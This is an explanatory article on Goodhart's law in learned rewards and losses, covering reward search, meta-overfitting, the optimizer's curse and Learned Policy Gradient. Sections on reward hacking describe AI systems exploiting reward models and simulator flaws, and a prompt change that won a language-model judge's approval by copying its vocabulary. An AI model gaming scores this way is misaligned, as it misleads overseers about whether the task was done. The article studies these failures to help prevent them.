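# Goodhart effects in learned reward and loss functions

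## How an outer score selects rewards and losses

In machine learning, a reward or loss function defines what training optimizes. People usually write these functions by hand, but researchers also use programs to search for them. Such a program trains an agent or model under each of many candidate functions, then keeps the function whose trained agent or model scores best on a separate measure. The selected function is a learned reward or learned loss. Its high score can mislead because the function may suit the particular tasks, agent, training length or simulator used in the search and do badly when any of these changes. Such failures are a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

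### Reinforcement learning and the two loops

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number $r_t$ to step $t$, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms give less weight to later rewards by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The standard objective, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it, is

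$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the environment and in the policy's own choices. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Searching for a reward adds a second layer of optimization. The inner loop trains one agent, the inner learner, under a fixed candidate reward. The outer loop changes the candidate reward according to how the trained learners perform. It maximizes the outer score, which much of the literature calls the fitness. A lifetime is one training run of an inner learner, from initialization to last update.

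*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods in which language models write reward code, describes one round of such a search. The task was to press a button with a simulated robot arm, and it came from a set of problems called Meta-World. A language model wrote eight reward functions as short programs, with components for steps such as reaching the button and pressing it. All eight passed a check for errors. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, then trained a separate policy under each reward for one million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. The search kept only the reward behind the best policy. It gave the language model a record of how that reward's components had changed during training, and the model revised the code for the next round. Most of the full searches in the study ran for five rounds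 of eight candidates, so each of those trained 40 policies to produce a single reward.

### The reward design problem

The same study states the general problem in one line:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here $R$ is one candidate reward, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidates allowed in the search, and $M$ is the environment. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure, which takes a reward and returns a policy trained in $M$ under that reward. $F$ is the outer score, which assigns a number to the trained policy, such as 0.8 if it succeeds in eight of ten test episodes. The expectation averages over chance in training and testing, $\arg\max$ gives the candidates with the highest average, and $R^*$ is one of these.

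In this formula, the reward affects the score only through the learner it trains, so $R^*$ need not resemble $F$ or make sense as a description of the task. Because $\mathcal{A}$ and $M$ are fixed, $R^*$ is the best reward for one learning procedure in one environment.

An agent can do better by $F$ when it trains on something else. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) poses the problem in evolutionary terms and gives a small example. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, and thirst keeps coming back. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return that follows each action.

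Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For each reward they ran many lifetimes, with food and water in different places, and averaged the fitness. The best reward gave the agent −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, and positive values for being fed. It penalized thirst even though thirst was not part of the fitness measure. Rewards that could only distinguish fed from hungry did worse, and the simplest one, a positive value for being fed and zero otherwise, did very badly. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped. Fitness peaked when thirst lowered the reward by 0.04, and rewards that made water too attractive kept the agent from eating often enough.

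In a second experiment, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step lifetime. The winning reward favoured opening boxes, even though this did not increase fitness during the first 10,000 steps. By the time food appeared in the boxes, the agent had already learned to open them.

Sorg (2011) explained why in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a dissertation from the same research group. A learner with unlimited time, memory and computation would need only the designer's own objective, but real learners are bounded, and a different reward can make up for their limits. Sorg therefore separates the designer's reward, which evaluates the agent, from the agent's reward, which guides its learning. Ordinary practice uses one function for both. For example, a designer who wants a chess program to win might also reward it for capturing the opponent's queen, because wins are rare and provide little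 feedback.

The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, holds that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions on preferences under which the hypothesis is true, and covers the case where a designer holds the goal and a separate agent receives the reward. The result concerns whether a reward can express a goal, but a reward that does so perfectly may still be a poor one for a bounded agent to learn from.

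Sorg also noted that if the set $\mathcal{R}$ includes the designer's own reward, the optimal reward does at least as well, because it is the highest-scoring reward in the set. This guarantee covers only the learner and environment in the formula. It also assumes that the search finds the true maximum, whereas a real search estimates each candidate's score from a limited number of training runs.

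In current systems, too, the best reward differs from the obvious one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between each round's winning reward and the reference reward, the hand-written one supplied with the environment. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On ten Meta-World tasks, the winners' average distance was between 0.2 and 0.3. Five rounds of search moved them slightly further from the reference reward, and closeness to it did not predict how well the trained policy performed (rank correlation of −0.08).

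### Learned losses

A loss function acts at a different point in training. Where a reward assigns values to events in the environment, a loss determines how the learner's parameters change. In a form adapted from the one that Beck and colleagues give, the problem of learning a loss is

$$\theta^* \in \arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[F(\phi_N)\right], \qquad \phi_{j+1} = \phi_j - \alpha \nabla_{\phi} L_\theta(\phi_j, D_j)$$

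The right-hand formula is the inner loop. The learner has parameters $\phi_j$ after $j$ updates and uses data $D_j$ for the next one. The loss $L_\theta$ has its own adjustable parameters $\theta$. The learner takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction opposite to the gradient $\nabla_\phi L_\theta$, which points where the loss rises fastest. The left-hand formula is the outer loop, which searches for the $\theta$ whose learners score highest after $N$ updates, on average over tasks $M$ from a distribution $p(M)$. The same formulas cover ordinary supervised learning if $D_j$ is a set of labelled examples and the score $F$ is accuracy on held-out examples.

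Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, show the difference between a learned reward and a learned loss. These methods raise or lower the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. A learned reward changes the inputs to this estimate, but the learner's own algorithm still discounts the rewards, computes the advantage and determines the update. A learned loss can replace the advantage with a function of the whole episode, which directly sets how strongly the update raises or lowers each action's probability. Doubling that function doubles the plain gradient step above, whereas doubling every reward often changes little because many algorithms rescale advantages before using them. Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL, two update rules found by such searches, control the learner's updates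 directly in this way.

A loss can therefore do more to improve a learner, but it can also depend more on that learner's peculiarities. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found experimentally that learned rewards carried over to other kinds of agents and to changed environment dynamics. The paper attributes this to rewards capturing "what" an agent should strive for, whereas methods that transfer a policy capture "how" it should behave. A learned loss also contains a good deal of "how", but it concerns how the agent learns rather than how it acts.

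### Three ways to search

If the candidate is a neural network or a formula with adjustable numbers, the outer loop can compute the meta-gradient, the derivative of the outer score with respect to those numbers, by working back through the learner's updates. Zheng and colleagues learned their rewards this way over multiple lifetimes. Working back through thousands of updates takes too much memory, and the derivatives tend to vanish or explode, so most methods score the policy after only one or a few updates. Beck and colleagues point out that this gives a biased estimate of how the policy will do at the end of training, though it often helps in practice.

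Evolutionary search needs no derivatives. It generates a population of candidates, runs the inner loop for each, and builds the next population from the better ones. This takes many more training runs, but it works better with long lifetimes, and the candidates can be symbolic formulas or programs. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, evolved reward functions that helped agents learn faster than the task's natural reward did.

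Language models have since taken over proposing the changes. An evolutionary algorithm alters a program more or less at random, whereas a language model can base its edits on the task description and the training record, as in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The rest of the loop is unchanged. The edits are often modest. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most of the generated rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

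### Goodhart's law with two optimizers

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. In reinforcement learning it usually concerns a hand-written reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy that approximates them. Sorg recalls an early example in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for riding towards it. The agent rode in circles because there was no penalty for riding away.

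The bicycle example has one optimizer and one proxy, but a search for a reward has two of each. The inner learner maximizes the candidate reward, and the outer loop chooses among candidate rewards to maximize the outer score. Optimization pressure therefore acts on the reward itself as well as on the learner's behaviour.

One problem is that the outer score is itself a proxy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 policies from reward searches on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The study had only two raters, both of them authors, but it also found that simple scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward, a result that does not depend on the raters' judgment. Better search over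 rewards cannot fix the outer score and may well find more ways to exploit it.

Even a perfect outer score is measured only under particular conditions during the search, and Sorg's experiments show how closely the winning reward can depend on them. In a grid world with worms in one corner and fish in another, a worm was worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1.0, but the agent could catch a fish only by carrying a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each training length from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Up to 25,000 steps, the winning reward led the agent to eat worms, and from 26,000 steps it led the agent to catch fish. Between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the winner rewarded worms highly and penalized fish heavily, reversing the designer's preference, because an agent could learn to fish in that time but would not catch enough to make up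 for the effort. The 25,000-step reward was right for its training length, but an agent that kept learning under it went on eating worms and was overtaken by the agent with the 26,000-step reward. When the agent explored more at random, the switch to fish happened at a longer training length.

Meta-overfitting is the general name for a gain in the outer score that does not carry over to new conditions. A winner can be fitted to four things:

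- The tasks. The search scores candidates on a set of meta-training tasks, and the winner may exploit features that the unseen meta-test tasks lack.
- The learner. The winner may compensate for the weaknesses of one algorithm, architecture or choice of settings; Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently after a change of hyperparameters alone.
- The training length. A reward or loss that gives the best result after a short lifetime may stall or do harm in a longer one.
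- The environment or simulator. The winner may encourage behaviour that works only because of some detail of the simulated physics, and that fails on a real robot or in a corrected simulator.

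## Why the best-scoring candidate falls short of its score

A search keeps a candidate because its score was high, but a high score can come from merit, luck or a flaw in the test. The winner therefore tends to do worse later than its score suggests, and sometimes worse than a candidate the search rejected.

### Overfit rewards and losses

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, define overfitting by comparing two rewards. A learning context $d$ is one combination of algorithm, hyperparameters and environment. $D_1$ is the set of contexts used to choose the reward, possibly just one, and $D$ is the wider distribution of contexts in which the reward should work. In the notation used so far, a reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

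$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D_1}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_d(r_1))\right] > \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D_1}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_d(r_2))\right]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_d(r_1))\right] < \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_d(r_2))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_d(r)$ is the policy that results from training under $r$ in context $d$, and $F$ is the outer score. Suppose $r_1$ scores 0.9 in the search context and averages 0.5 over $D$, while $r_2$ scores 0.8 and averages 0.7. Then $r_1$ is overfit. If $r_2$ averaged only 0.4 over $D$, the comparison would not show overfitting. The score of $r_1$ would still drop by 0.4 outside the search context, but some contexts are harder, and every reward may do worse in them.

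The definition sets no minimum difference. In a large set of candidates, almost any winner will have some rival that does very slightly better over $D$, so the sizes of the two differences matter more than whether the winner meets the definition.

The definition extends to learned losses. A loss replaces part of the algorithm, so the context now consists of what remains: the architecture, the optimizer and its step size, the data, and the number of updates $N_d$. If $\phi_d(L)$ denotes the parameters after $N_d$ updates under loss $L$, then $L_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ when some $L_2$ satisfies

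$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D_1}\left[F(\phi_d(L_1))\right] > \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D_1}\left[F(\phi_d(L_2))\right]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\left[F(\phi_d(L_1))\right] < \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\left[F(\phi_d(L_2))\right]$$

A loss that performs best after 100 updates but not after 10,000 can be overfit in this sense, because the number of updates is part of the context.

An inflated score and a bad choice are different problems. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate them for searches over settings such as learning rates. Let $S(r)$ be a candidate's recorded score, $V(r)$ its true value, and $r^*_t$ the candidate with the highest score after $t$ trials. With signs reversed, because the original uses errors instead of scores, the two quantities are

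$$\text{meta-overfitting}_t = S(r^*_t) - V(r^*_t), \qquad \text{overtuning}_t = \max_{s \le t} V(r^*_s) - V(r^*_t)$$

Meta-overfitting is the gap between the leader's score and its value. Overtuning is the value lost by replacing an earlier leader with a worse one. Overtuning requires a gap for the old leader or the new one, because the new leader has a higher score but a lower value. A gap without overtuning is common, however, since the ranking can still be right when the scores are wrong, as when every score is 0.1 too high.

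Schneider and colleagues reanalysed data from seven large studies, excluding the 38.5% of runs in which the search had improved test performance by less than 0.001. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning was severe enough that the selected configuration was worse than the first one tried. These searches tuned supervised models, whose training is usually more stable than reinforcement learning, so these rates may not apply to reward search.

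### Selection on noise

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error.

In a reward search, the error in a candidate's score comes from random initial parameters, chance in exploration, and the particular tasks used for scoring. Suppose a candidate's score is $S = V + \varepsilon$, where the true value $V$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables. Scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. Half their variance comes from real differences between candidates, so a candidate with score $s$ has an expected true value of $s/2$.

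The search keeps the highest of $n$ scores. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula for the expected value of any ranked draw, which for the largest of $n$ standard normal draws becomes

$$m_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \phi(x)\, dx$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. This gives $m_{16} \approx 1.77$ and $m_{1000} \approx 3.24$. The winner's expected score is $\sqrt{2}\, m_n$ and its expected value is half that. The best of 16 candidates scores about 2.5 and is worth about 1.25. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. The larger search finds a better reward, but it also overstates that reward by 2.3 instead of 1.25.

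Decision analysts know this effect as the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not need normal distributions or independent errors. Let $\hat{r}$ be the candidate with the highest score and $r^\circ$ the one with the highest true value. Then

$$S(\hat{r}) - V(\hat{r}) \;\ge\; S(\hat{r}) - V(r^\circ) \;\ge\; S(r^\circ) - V(r^\circ)$$

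The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher value than $r^\circ$, and the right one because no candidate has a higher score than $\hat{r}$. If each score is correct on average, the last expression averages zero, so the winner's average overstatement is zero or more. Unbiased scores therefore don't prevent the winner's score from being too high on average.

The overstatement is largest when the candidates are equally good, because the winner's lead is then due entirely to noise. With noise of standard deviation 1, the top scorer among three equal candidates scores 0.85 too high on average, and the top scorer among ten scores 1.54 too high. The overstatement shrinks as the candidates' true values move apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an error in their original simulation but uphold this conclusion. The overstatement also shrinks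 when the errors are positively correlated, which is a reason to score all candidates on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks then raises every score and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged.

Training each candidate several times also reduces the noise, but it leaves less of the budget for trying other candidates. In the normal example, training each of 16 candidates four times and averaging lowers the winner's expected score to 1.97 and raises its expected value to 1.58. Using the same 64 runs on 64 different candidates gives a winner with an expected score of 3.31 and an expected value of about 1.66. The wider search finds a slightly better reward, but the winner's score is much less accurate.

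*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their environment, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct it. In the example, the correction halves every score, which fixes the estimate without changing the winner. The winner can change when some candidates have noisier scores than others. If the noise variance is 3 for a candidate that scores 3.0 and 1/3 for one that scores 2.0, their expected values are 0.75 and 1.5, so the lower-scoring candidate is the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the distributions. Someone running a reward search could estimate the noise by repeating some training runs, but would have less evidence about the spread of true values in a new set of candidates.

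### When more search does harm

With normal error, the winner's expected value keeps rising with the number of candidates, but this depends on large errors being very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model, where the measure equals the goal plus independent error, under different error distributions. With normal error, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates fades extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the goal stops improving beyond some point. With power-law error, which has far more extreme values, the correlation among the top candidates can turn negative, and stricter selection then lowers the goal.

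As a rough rule, when the measure's error follows a power law, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Power-law error can occur in an unbounded return but not in a success rate, because a success rate stays between 0 and 1.

Independent error can cancel the benefit of selection, but to make the winner worse than a random candidate, high scores must go together with low value. A flaw in the simulator or scoring code can have this effect. Suppose that 99% of candidates behave as in the normal example, and 1% lead the learner to exploit a flaw, with a score of 10 and a true value of −3. An ordinary candidate almost never scores 10, so an exploiting candidate wins whenever the search tries one. The chance of that is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about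 15% for 16 candidates and nearly 100% for 1,000. The winner's expected true value is

$$0.149 \times (-3) + 0.851 \times 1.25 \approx 0.62 \quad (n = 16)$$

$$0.99996 \times (-3) + 0.00004 \times 2.29 \approx -3.00 \quad (n = 1{,}000)$$

| Candidates tried | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's value, noise only | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's value with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
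| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 9% | 0.70 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | over 99.99% | −3.00 |

The expected value peaks at nine candidates and drops below zero at a little over 40. These figures assume that the candidates are independent. An evolutionary search or a language model builds new candidates from earlier winners, so once it has found an exploit, the share of candidates that contain an exploit can rise well above 1%.

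Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches a region in which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One of their examples is an instrument that underreports wind speeds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. In the search example, a pilot with 12 candidates has an 89% chance of including no exploit, in which case its scores would make a larger search look safe. Halving the scores does not help, because the exploit's score of 5 still wins. A score of 10 would look suspicious, at seven standard deviations above the ordinary mean, but an exploit might not stand out if the score were a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%.

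*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) finds a similar rise and fall in an exact calculation for a language model with five possible outputs. The output with the highest proxy score has a probability of 0.5% and a true reward of only 0.10. As $n$ grows, picking the best-scoring of $n$ samples first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the rare output becomes almost certain to appear. A small trial can therefore easily miss the flaw. In a second version, the largest scoring error falls on an output that already has a probability of 50%, and selection lowers the average true reward in searches of any size.

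Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under this kind of selection, expected true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. Their theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose, for example, that 90% of candidates are worth 0, the next 9% by score are worth 1, the next 0.9% are worth 0, and the top 0.1% are worth 1. The best of 30 is then worth 0.73 on average, the best of 300 is worth 0.31, and the best of 3,000 is worth 0.95. If true value rises and then falls with the score, expected true reward changes direction at most once. It may not change direction at all, as in the second version of Wahi's example, where selection does harm from the start. If a search space contains several flaws and several good solutions, value can recover after a drop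 as the search grows, and an early rise does not guarantee that larger searches will also help.

### Causal and adversarial effects

Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a proxy that was only correlated with the goal. For example, a reward search may score policies after short training runs because policies that learn fast usually end up good. Among ordinary rewards, this correlation may exist because both early and final performance depend on how well the reward describes the task. But the search can also raise early performance directly, for instance with a large bonus for an easy first step, without improving final performance. Wahi reports a search over prompts in which one change raised the share of explanations that a language-model judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects stayed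 the same.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The form closest to reward search is what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A regulator sets an incentive to raise a metric, and the agent responds by changing something the regulator had assumed was fixed. An outer loop similarly sets incentives for an inner learner, which may find a quirk in the simulator's physics that no designer had considered. This can happen even if the learner has no information about the outer score.

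*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not expect deliberate manipulation in its experiments because its models were too weak, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Weakness is not a good reason to rule out manipulation in a search where a capable language model writes the rewards and reads the training records.

### A bound on the gap

Statistical theory limits how far luck in the choice of tasks can mislead a search. Take $K$ candidates fixed in advance and $N$ tasks drawn independently from a distribution $P$, with every score between 0 and 1. Let $\hat{F}(r)$ be a candidate's average score on the $N$ tasks and $F_P(r)$ its expected score over all of $P$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two differ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$ for any one candidate, and so at most $2Ke^{-2N\epsilon^2}$ for at least one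 of the $K$. Setting this to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\max_{r}\left|\hat{F}(r) - F_P(r)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

A realistic $K$ is 5,196, the size of Booth and colleagues' largest set of candidates, which they used to test whether rewards transfer between learners. They built the set by allowing nine values for each of four states and removing rewards that clearly encoded the wrong task. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.78 for 10 tasks, which is almost useless for scores between 0 and 1. It is about 0.25 for 100 tasks and 0.08 for 1,000. When the bound holds, the winner's expected score is at most twice the bound below the best candidate's.

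The number of candidates matters much less than the number of tasks. With a million candidates and 1,000 tasks, the bound is only 0.09. But $K$ has to count every candidate the search could have produced, because a search that learns from its scores uses results on the same tasks to choose later candidates. For programs of exactly 1,000 bits, $K = 2^{1000}$ and the bound with 1,000 tasks is 0.59, and most reward programs are longer.

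A more serious limit is that the bound compares scores on sampled tasks with the average over the same distribution $P$, for the same learner and training length. Let $Q$ be the conditions in which people will use the reward, and let $G$ measure what the designer wants. A candidate's shortfall then splits into

$$\hat{F}(r) - G_Q(r) = \underbrace{\hat{F}(r) - F_P(r)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{F_P(r) - F_Q(r)}_{\text{changed conditions}} + \underbrace{F_Q(r) - G_Q(r)}_{\text{wrong outer score}}$$

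The bound covers only sampling error. If $Q$ mostly overlaps with $P$, the effect of changed conditions is also limited. For example, if 5% of new tasks are of a kind the search never included and the rest follow $P$, expected performance can shift by at most 0.05. But if every run in the search lasted one million steps and every later run lasts ten million, the conditions don't overlap at all, and performance could drop from 1 to 0. The same is true if the search used one algorithm and later runs use another. In the exploit example, testing on more tasks in the same faulty simulator would only confirm the score of 10.

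Researchers have proved sharper bounds for meta-learning, or learning how to learn. PAC-Bayesian bounds replace the count $K$ with a measure of how far the search has moved from a preference over candidates fixed beforehand, so they can remain useful even when the set of candidates is huge. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) extends them to any set of learning algorithms, which would include algorithms that differ in their reward or loss. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) studies bounds that tighten faster as data accumulates. As is usual in this theory, it assumes that training tasks and future tasks come independently from one distribution. As Beck and colleagues observe, searches generally work from samples of tasks without access to the true distribution, and the problem is worse when test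 tasks lie outside the range of the training tasks.

Booth and colleagues also note that their definition treats contexts as independent draws, whereas a person who has tried a reward with one algorithm will probably try it next with the same algorithm and different settings. An automated search often uses a single learner throughout. Its $D_1$ is then one hand-picked point in $D$, and adding tasks does not make it a representative sample of learners.

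### Similar failures with different causes

An inner policy can overfit its training levels even if the reward is sound. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with a fixed reward for reaching a coin. Test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeably even with 16,000. The reward was correct on every level, so the problem was in the policy. Training a new policy on the test levels with the same reward helps to distinguish an overfit policy from an overfit reward. If the new policy succeeds, the old policy was at fault, whereas an overfit reward can lead the new policy to fail too.

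Reward hacking of a fixed reward is also a different failure, because it occurs under the same conditions in which the policy trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studies policies optimized against a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an output is, and compares the reward model's scores with a separate "gold" score. If the reward model has learned to use length as a sign of quality, for instance, optimization can produce longer answers that are no better, so the policy scores highly on its own reward and poorly on the gold score. A search over rewards offers some protection, because a policy that exploits its reward without doing the task gets a low outer score, and the outer loop then drops that reward. But the outer loop can only drop rewards whose exploits the inner learner discovers during the search, and a stronger learner may find others later.

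Finally, the outer score may have been wrong from the start. The winner can then transfer to new tasks, learners and training lengths and still behave in ways nobody wanted, as with humanoid policies that earn most of the reference reward by moving unnaturally. Testing on held-out tasks cannot reveal this if they use the same faulty score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* analyses an extreme case, where a highly capable agent optimizes a fixed, misspecified objective about outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, making such an objective safe would take an impractical amount of information about the designer's preferences. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. More training tasks would add information about the environment but none about the designer's preferences.

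## Overfitting to the training tasks

Learned update rules, a kind of learned loss, provide the best evidence of how badly a search can overfit to its training tasks. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers searched for such rules on toy grid worlds, on random neural networks that act as games, and on as many as 103 video games. They then used the best rules to train new agents on benchmarks outside the search. Because the rules share a basic design, differences in how well they transfer are easier to attribute to their training tasks.

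### Learned Policy Gradient

Earlier learned rules relied on a hand-designed value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient, a rule that doesn't rely on one. The search for this rule also had to determine what an agent should predict and how its predictions should affect the policy.

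The inner learner has parameters $\phi$ and outputs a policy $\pi_\phi(a|s)$ and a prediction vector $y_\phi(s)$ for each state $s$. The vector contains 30 nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and nobody specifies what it means.

Training repeats four steps. First, the agent acts for 20 time steps, and for each of them the rule receives

$$x_t = \left[r_t,\; d_t,\; \gamma,\; \pi_\phi(a_t|s_t),\; y_\phi(s_t),\; y_\phi(s_{t+1})\right]$$

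where $r_t$ is the reward, $d_t$ marks the end of an episode and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The remaining entries are the probability of the chosen action and the prediction vectors for the current and next states. The list leaves out what the agent observed and which action it chose. The same rule can therefore train agents with any kind of observation or action, and it cannot memorize that, for example, moving left pays off. The list also leaves out how far training has progressed, which matters when lifetimes change length.

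Second, an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory along a sequence, reads these inputs from the last step to the first, so its output for each step can depend on what followed. Oh and colleagues cleared the memory at the end of each episode. This improved generalization in preliminary tests because it made patterns peculiar to one environment harder to exploit.

Third, the network outputs a number $\hat{\pi}$ and a target vector $\hat{y}$ for every step. Fourth, the learner's parameters move in the direction

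$$\Delta\phi \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a|s)\,\hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\phi D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(y_\phi(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\right)\right]$$

A positive $\hat{\pi}$ raises the probability of the action and a negative one lowers it. If $\hat{\pi}$ were the advantage, the first term would be an ordinary policy gradient. The second term, weighted by $\alpha_y$, pulls the prediction towards its target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

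The predictions affect behaviour only because the LSTM takes them as input in later updates, so at the start of the search the vector had no meaning and the network made no use of it. By the end, the vector worked much like a value function. Some entries were high around rewarding states, and the high values spread to neighbouring states. A small network could recover the true state values from the vector almost as accurately as from values learned by a standard method. A variant of the rule with an ordinary value function did much worse on the training tasks.

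The outer loop adjusts the rule's own parameters $\theta$. It maximizes $G$, the return of the learner's policy after $N$ updates, averaged over environments $M$ and initial parameters $\phi_0$. The meta-gradient is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}_{M,\,\phi_0}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\phi_N}(a|s)\; G\right]$$

The final parameters $\phi_N$ depend on $\theta$ because the rule produced every update that led to them. If an action taken by the trained policy brings a high return, the outer loop changes $\theta$ so that the same series of updates would have made that action more likely. Oh and colleagues backpropagated through only five updates at a time. Each update used 1,280 steps of experience, and lifetimes lasted 1 million to 30 million steps, so five updates covered less than 1% of a lifetime.

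The search ran 960 lifetimes in parallel for about ten billion steps in total. It was unstable without several additions, such as penalties on large targets and on overconfident predictions. A separate procedure chose the learner's step size for each training environment, but in a new environment a person has to choose it, as with hand-designed algorithms.

### From toy tasks to Atari

The meta-training tasks came in three kinds, with five variants of each. In tabular grid worlds, the agent collected objects whose positions stayed fixed throughout its lifetime, and the learner was a table with one entry per state. In random grid worlds, the objects moved every episode, which required a neural network. In delayed chains, the agent's first choice determined whether it received +1 or −1 at the end of an episode of 5 to 50 steps, and some variants added random rewards before the end.

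On most of these tasks, Learned Policy Gradient outperformed A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm that combines a policy gradient with a value function. Oh and colleagues then used the learned rule to train agents on 57 Atari video games, with images as observations and much larger networks. The agents exceeded human performance on 14 of them. This was surprisingly good for a rule developed mostly on lookup tables, but A2C was still better overall. The learned rule beat A2C on Tutankham, learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge.

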